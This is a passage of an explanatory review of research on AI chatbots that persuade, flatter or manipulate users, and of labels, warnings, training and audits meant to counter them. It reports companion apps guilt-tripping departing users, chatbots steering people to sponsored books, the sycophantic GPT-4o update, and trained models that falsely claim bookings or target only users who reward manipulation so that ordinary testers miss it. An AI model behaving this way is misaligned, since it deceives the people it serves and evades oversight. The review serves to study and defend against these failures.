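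Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for reasoning errors that might mislead readers. They found that 44% of comments used a vivid case in place of evidence of how common something was. But another language model classified the comments, and the figures don't measure the effect on readers. The comparison with human commenters relies on earlier studies of the forum rather than the same discussions, so differences in subject could explain part of the gap.

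The Zurich researchers reported in a preprint, since removed, that their AI comments changed people's views three to six times as often as human comments. This is weak evidence that AI argues better than people. The researchers compared the best of 16 AI drafts with whatever ordinary users had posted, including hasty one-line replies. They counted a comment as successful if the person awarded it a "delta", the forum's public mark for a changed opinion, but people can also give deltas out of courtesy. Some of those people may have been bots. The invented identities could also explain part of the effect, since a reader may reasonably give weight to a trauma counsellor's account of trauma.

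The public archive doesn't identify which model or method produced each comment, so nobody can use it to check whether the personal details helped. The experiment deceived real users without their consent, but it can't show whether their opinions ended up worse.

### Sponsored recommendations

A company that sells recommendations has a financial reason to give its chatbot hidden goals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a free book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Participants used either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured.

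| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

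The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and most people did. Only 22.3% of those who used the chatbot instructed to persuade reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) also found that sponsorship affected the recommendations of 12 models, though it did not test people.

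The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books highly, but caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted what people chose. These are correlations, because the chatbots varied their tactics from one conversation to the next. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, and a flat description of a good novel can be accurate.

Hiding its intention made the book chatbot less persuasive, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a chatbot persuaded people more when they did not know its aim. The two results are compatible because the book chatbot had to tone down its sales pitch to avoid notice, and it described rival books more fully. With "Sponsored" labels and a warning, 5.7 percentage points fewer people chose a sponsored book, but the difference was not significant. The researchers also recruited the group that saw the labels about two weeks after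 the other group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

It is less clear that the shoppers lost anything. The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they should have been as good as the rest, though a real advertiser might pay to promote worse or more expensive products. When participants could swap their book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as genuine conviction, but the test is weak because most participants preferred the dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by 1.2 points in the search group.

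### Advertising in ChatGPT

The ads OpenAI introduced in 2026 are closer to those of the placement-only chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing them on 9 February with logged-in US adults on the free version or the low-cost Go plan. Subscribers to the more expensive plans saw no ads. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* describes the planned format as a labelled placement below the answer, shown when a sponsored product is relevant to the conversation.

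OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it never sells users' data to advertisers and that people can turn off personalisation. Users of the free version can opt out of ads if they accept fewer daily messages. *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*, in The Hans India, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised not to accept money to influence the answers. MediaPost reports that the company also promised not to optimise for engagement.

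*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity for this approach, which leaves the answer unchanged and adds a matching ad separately. Google plans to put sponsored recommendations in its AI-generated answers, and these sound less separate.

Outsiders will find it hard to check the promise about answers. If ChatGPT gives a hotel a lukewarm description, the reader can't tell whether the hotel is mediocre or a competitor has paid. Auditors could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers, but they would miss any slant that affected both. The book experiment shows what a company could do with a persuasive chatbot, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or any other company does this to real customers.

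### Companion apps and goodbyes

Other companies profit from keeping people talking. AI companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai make money from subscriptions, purchases and, in some cases, advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell from a prepared list. Two of the researchers then classified 200 of each app's replies.

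They judged 59.0% of the replies from PolyBuzz to be manipulative, 57.0% from Talkie, 31.0% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, or described it grabbing the user by the arm. The 37% in the paper's abstract is the average for the first five apps, and the average for all six is 31%.

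In an experiment testing whether such replies work, 1,161 people chatted with a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. After the polite farewell, people on average sent 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 seconds. All five manipulative replies kept people longer. After the most effective one, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people on average sent 3.60 more messages and stayed 98 seconds.

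People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and the experiment found no sign that enjoyment or guilt kept them there. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. An extra minute or so does little harm, and the experiment measured only one goodbye. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, so using them may not help the business.

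The manipulative replies came from real products, but the evidence that they work comes from an experiment with an imitation of one. The test of the apps also doesn't show why the companions reply this way. Their makers may have instructed them to, or training may have rewarded longer conversations. The models could also be imitating clingy characters from fiction, especially on Character.ai, where users create the characters. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which fits the idea that commercial pressure is the cause, but one app isn't enough to establish that.

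### Training for approval

A chatbot can learn to manipulate users even if nobody wants it to. Developers often collect people's ratings of a chatbot's replies, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores higher. De Freitas and colleagues cite research that links flattery to this kind of training.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about business plans whose sums don't add up. An honest reply points out the mistake, which disappoints them, and they give it 3.5 out of 5. A flattering reply gets 4.5 from people who don't notice the mistake and 1 from those who do. If 20% notice, the expected rating for flattery is

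0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.8

That is higher than 3.5, so training favours the inaccurate reply. Flattery has the advantage until about 29% of users notice the mistake. The chatbot would score even better if it could tell from the conversation who was likely to notice, and flattered only the others:

0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 4.3

| What the chatbot does | Accurate replies | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
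| Is honest with everyone | 100% | 3.5 |
| Flatters everyone | 0% | 3.8 |
| Flatters only people who won't notice | 20% | 4.3 |

Training on user ratings can also reward deception. A chatbot that falsely claims to have booked a flight may get a good rating from a user who rates it before checking.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained small, openly available language models on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one task, the model learned to tell users that it had made a booking when the booking system had returned an error. In another, it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

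When only 2% of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else (last row of the table). This makes the manipulation hard to catch, because a tester who behaves like a typical user will see nothing wrong.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward terrible advice. Real people might rate such advice lower, especially after suffering the consequences. Companies also combine user ratings with other training signals. The simulation is still good evidence that, if some users reward manipulation, training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone instructing the model to manipulate.

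Later work found similar effects when models competed for customers and votes. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The audiences were also language models, so the results show what the training rewarded, not how real shoppers or voters would respond.

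Some evidence from real people comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and then gave people three to ten minutes to check their answers. The training made the models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks, and people approved more of the wrong answers. This shows that such training can mislead people, but not that it harmed them, since they were evaluating answers in a study.

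### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case involving real users began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and supporting people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It said the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

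In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and said each may have contributed. Its account supports the idea that training for approval encourages flattery, but can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

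OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A flattering model is good at winning approval, so asking whether people liked the update was a poor way to detect flattery.

OpenAI's explanation shows that a sycophantic model reached real users, but not how it affected them. Some may have quit a job or stopped a treatment because the model encouraged them, while others may have ignored its praise. The trial before the release could have provided some evidence, because it compared people who had the update with people who didn't. OpenAI could have asked both groups a few weeks later what they had decided and whether they regretted it.

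## Which protections reduce the influence

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, which protected every user at once. Most protections that researchers have tested leave the AI system unchanged. They involve telling people that content came from AI, revealing its purpose, teaching people how AI systems work, or changing the order in which people read and decide.

### Labels on AI-generated content

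The most common proposal is to label AI-generated content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

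The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale, regardless of the label. The AI label changed this increase by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label might therefore have reduced the influence by up to 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the total.

Without a label, 31% of participants thought that AI had written the message, so a label would have given them no new information. The messages also relied on facts and evidence, which can persuade people whoever presents them. A label without the word "expert" might have had more effect, because that word may have made the AI seem more authoritative.

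Other researchers have found that people respond less favourably to content labelled as AI-generated, though these studies often measured something other than changes in belief. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when a label named AI as the author. But people can rate an argument as weak and still move towards its conclusion. A study by Ballot et al., summarised in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, is harder to reconcile with the null result. Its 554 participants discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and the corrections reduced their belief less when they knew they were talking to an AI than when they thought they were talking to a person.

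Labels have other drawbacks. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false. Labelling only some items can make the others more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites this "implied truth effect" from research on credibility warnings. The effect persisted there even after researchers explained which items received warnings. If AI labels work the same way, people who ignore a labelling rule could seem more credible because others follow it.

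### Revealing a chatbot's purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some people a chatbot's instructions before they talked to it. They also tested a simple label on a third group, who saw only a card identifying the chatbot as AI before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points with the label, compared with 12.6 without it and 6.3 when people also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the label of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they already knew they were talking to an AI. In the group with no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

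Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the difference with the persuasion-knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. According to this model, people learn over time how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they examine the message more critically and think of counterarguments. A disclosure should therefore work only if it reveals an intention they had not already noticed.

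People who saw the chatbot's instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale) and reported more counterarguing (0.49 points higher). They weren't significantly angrier, so irritation alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. However, they answered these questions after rating the policy, so someone whose opinion had barely moved might have concluded that they had been arguing back.

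The researchers chose issues on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, and tested one model with one style of argument. The effect could weaken as people get used to such notices. But it could be larger outside the study, where people can close the chat as soon as they learn its purpose.

The disclosure made people find the campaign's methods less acceptable. The experiment did not test whether participants became better at telling good evidence from bad, so the disclosure may also have made them discount sound arguments.

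### What Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know that they are dealing with an AI system, but does not require them to disclose the chatbot's purpose. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who finished collecting data days before the rule began to apply, this kind of notice made no measurable difference to persuasion.

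The rule still has a purpose despite that result, because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, whatever the effect on their opinions. The experiment also used an obvious chatbot, so it provides little evidence about AI accounts that pose as people, like those in the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's separate regulation on political advertising as a model for a stronger rule. It requires advertisers to identify political advertisements, name their sponsors, and explain the logic of any targeting that uses personal data. A similar rule for chatbots would have to be binding and open to audit, because a company that wants to mislead users could also misdescribe its chatbot's purpose.

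### Warnings about flattery

A warning can disclose a chatbot's tendencies even if nobody gave it a hidden goal. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their behaviour as justified. One group saw no banner, and another saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. The other two groups saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and for one of them the warning added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

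The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. People's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and their willingness to make amends hardly changed.

This is limited evidence that the warnings failed. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For belief in being right, the confidence intervals for the two warnings allowed improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have a modest benefit, but it would be much smaller than the gap of roughly 0.6 that Cheng and colleagues found between agreeing and critical chatbots.

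Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through their feelings. The warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others without believing that it flatters them. A warning banner could even give them false confidence that they have corrected for the flattery.

### Flagging manipulation as it happens

More specific warnings have worked better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the third reply, about half of them saw a notice and a short tutorial on the warning system. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply, and users could open it to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and its possible motive.

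People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective without the tags and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages but disputed its claims in 28.4%. The tags may therefore have helped mainly by prompting people to examine the advice.

The tags were accurate because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A company that manipulates its users wouldn't supply this information, so an independent tool would have to work from the text alone.

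The researchers tried to identify manipulative chatbot replies but gave up. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was only 0.35 to 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was 0.01 to 0.11. A tool that unreliable would flag honest advice and miss manipulation. Every participant had a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much good advice people would reject because of false alarms.

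### Teaching people about AI

Training could protect people from chatbots whose purpose nobody discloses. The largest recent test is *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a September paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some participants read a 57-word warning before talking to a chatbot about politics. The warning said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. The conversations lasted at least three exchanges, and participants gave their opinions again immediately afterwards.

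The warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 48.1% across the experiments (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. This extra information made no significant difference, so people may not need to know a chatbot's particular aim if they know it could have one.

"About half" may overstate the benefit. The average reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so neither fraction is exact. The benefit may also be understated, because the chatbots usually argued against people's initial views, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not have been persuasion, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the real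 effect.

Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also made people discount accurate information. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant, but someone can trust AI as much as before and still reject a sound argument from a particular chatbot. The experiments also had no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the protection lasts until the next conversation.

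This warning worked when the ones about flattery and slanted autocomplete did not, and the reason is unclear. People may easily find objections to a chatbot that argues against them, but have little wish to look for objections to praise or to a sentence they are about to adopt as their own. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results don't support this explanation, because their disclosure worked about equally well whatever people had thought of the policy beforehand.

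Longer training has had mixed results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training, choosing the next word and learning which answers earn rewards. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then used a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or promoted a particular hotel.

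The role-play reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% confidence interval 4% to 65%). If half of an untrained group agreed, about 37% of a trained group would. The share who agreed was lower for all three chatbots, including the one raising money for charity, so the training may have reduced good influences as well as bad ones.

A smaller study found this drawback more clearly. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen of the students had first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails.

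| Students' decisions | Short general introduction | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong suggestion | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored a correct suggestion | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Right decision about whether to use the suggestion | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Only the difference in the second row was significant. The last row, calculated from the other two, suggests that the text made students more suspicious without making them more discerning. This conclusion is tentative because there were so few students. But TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a similar finding by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, in which encouraging people to distrust an AI adviser tended to make them perform worse.

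### Changing the order of the task

A designer can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, because they have already thought about the question. But in a study by Agudo and colleagues using simulated criminal cases, judging first did not make final decisions significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong.

Answering first can also make people ignore good advice. In the earlier example, a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have one of 10. If the person answers first and then gives the AI a weight of 0.34, as Logg and colleagues found in one experiment, the standard deviation of the final error is

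√(0.66² × 20² + 0.34² × 10²) ≈ 13.6

Someone who saw only the AI's answer and copied it would do better than someone who answered first, with errors that had a standard deviation of 10. If the AI were much worse, with a standard deviation of 40, answering first would give 19 and copying would give 40. The two approaches do equally well when the AI's standard deviation is about 14. So for people who would otherwise copy the AI, answering first helps if the AI is not much better than they are, and does harm if it is far better.

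Showing the chatbot one's own answer creates another risk. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. Training in how to write prompts reduced this mirroring but didn't stop errors from spreading through the conversation. People who want an independent opinion would do better to write down their answer without showing it to the chatbot.

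Delaying the AI's answer gives people time to form their own but doesn't require them to. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists delay among the strategies researchers have studied for AI-assisted decisions. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who spent longer deciding accepted fewer wrong suggestions (a correlation of −0.41) but ignored more correct ones (0.35). These are only correlations, because the students chose how long to spend and the researchers never delayed an answer. They suggest that extra time makes people rely less on the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

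Showing sources looks more promising because it gives people something to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

Showing people the sources before the summary is a stronger measure. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI summary moved product ratings by an average of 0.39 points when people had already read four reviews, compared with 0.89 when they had not. This protects people from a slanted summary, but it also means they benefit less from an accurate one.

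Paying people to be accurate has helped only partly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered 27% of questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. Payment raised accuracy with AI to 16%. It also raised the share of AI users willing to admit that they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% among people without AI. The researchers had picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) acknowledges that people may behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

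### Changing the system

Protections that depend on vigilance require users to stay alert in every conversation. Limits on the AI system would also cover people who never read a warning, but outsiders need a way to check that the limits hold.

A developer can reduce slant by instructing a model to represent the main positions fairly, or by removing instructions that favour one of them. An auditor would test for slant by giving the model matched questions and texts from opposing sides and comparing its answers with a baseline that both sides accept. The auditor would also need to see the operator's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's slant on abortion to a single guideline only because X had published its guidelines.

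Developers can reduce flattery by no longer rewarding chatbots only for users' approval. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose answers that include several perspectives and chatbots that ask questions before taking a side, though they did not test either. An auditor could check for flattery by describing the same quarrel to a chatbot from each person's point of view. If the chatbot tells both people they were entirely right, it is flattering at least one of them.

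Audits of flattery need many different test users. If a model manipulated only the 2% of users who reward it, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a test with 50 randomly chosen user profiles would have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% chance of including at least one of these users. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 profiles. Even then, the auditor must recognise the manipulation in a single conversation.

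Limits on false claims have the best evidence. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. But operators can delete that instruction, so a lasting limit has to come from the model's training or the provider's rules. To check that such a limit works, auditors would need a sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and independent fact-checkers to verify the claims. They would also have to look for misleading omissions.

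### The protections compared

The measured effects below come from different tasks and scales, so their sizes can't be ranked directly.

| Protection | Mechanism addressed | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Not knowing that AI wrote it | No detectable change in a 9.74-point shift | Labels can also discredit true content |
| AI label on a chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Not knowing that it is AI | Shift of 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label | Little new information for users |
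| Disclosure of purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Hidden intent | Shift of 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 | Relies on an honest operator; may weaken sound arguments |
| Tags on manipulative replies (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | Unnoticed tactics | Shift of 3.3 points, compared with 15.3 | Needs the chatbot's own plan; false alarms untested |
| Warning about flattery (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Unnoticed agreement | No significant change in belief in being right | Lower trust; possible false reassurance |
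| Brief warning about persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) | Not expecting persuasion | Opinion change 48% smaller | Effect on accurate information and duration unknown |
| Role-play as a language model (Fan and colleagues) | Poor understanding of AI | Odds of being persuaded 42% lower | May also reduce charitable giving |
| Text about ChatGPT's limits (Puppart and Aru) | Uncritical trust | No significant drop in wrong suggestions accepted | Correct suggestions ignored 37% of the time, compared with 19% |
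| Own answer first (Agudo and colleagues) | Anchoring | No significant gain in final accuracy when the AI was wrong | People may give good advice too little weight |
| Reviews before the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Early influence of the summary | Summary moved ratings by 0.39 points, compared with 0.89 | Less use of an accurate summary |
| Instruction to be accurate (Costello and colleagues) | False claims | About two-thirds less power to promote conspiracy theories | Operators can remove it; true claims can still mislead |
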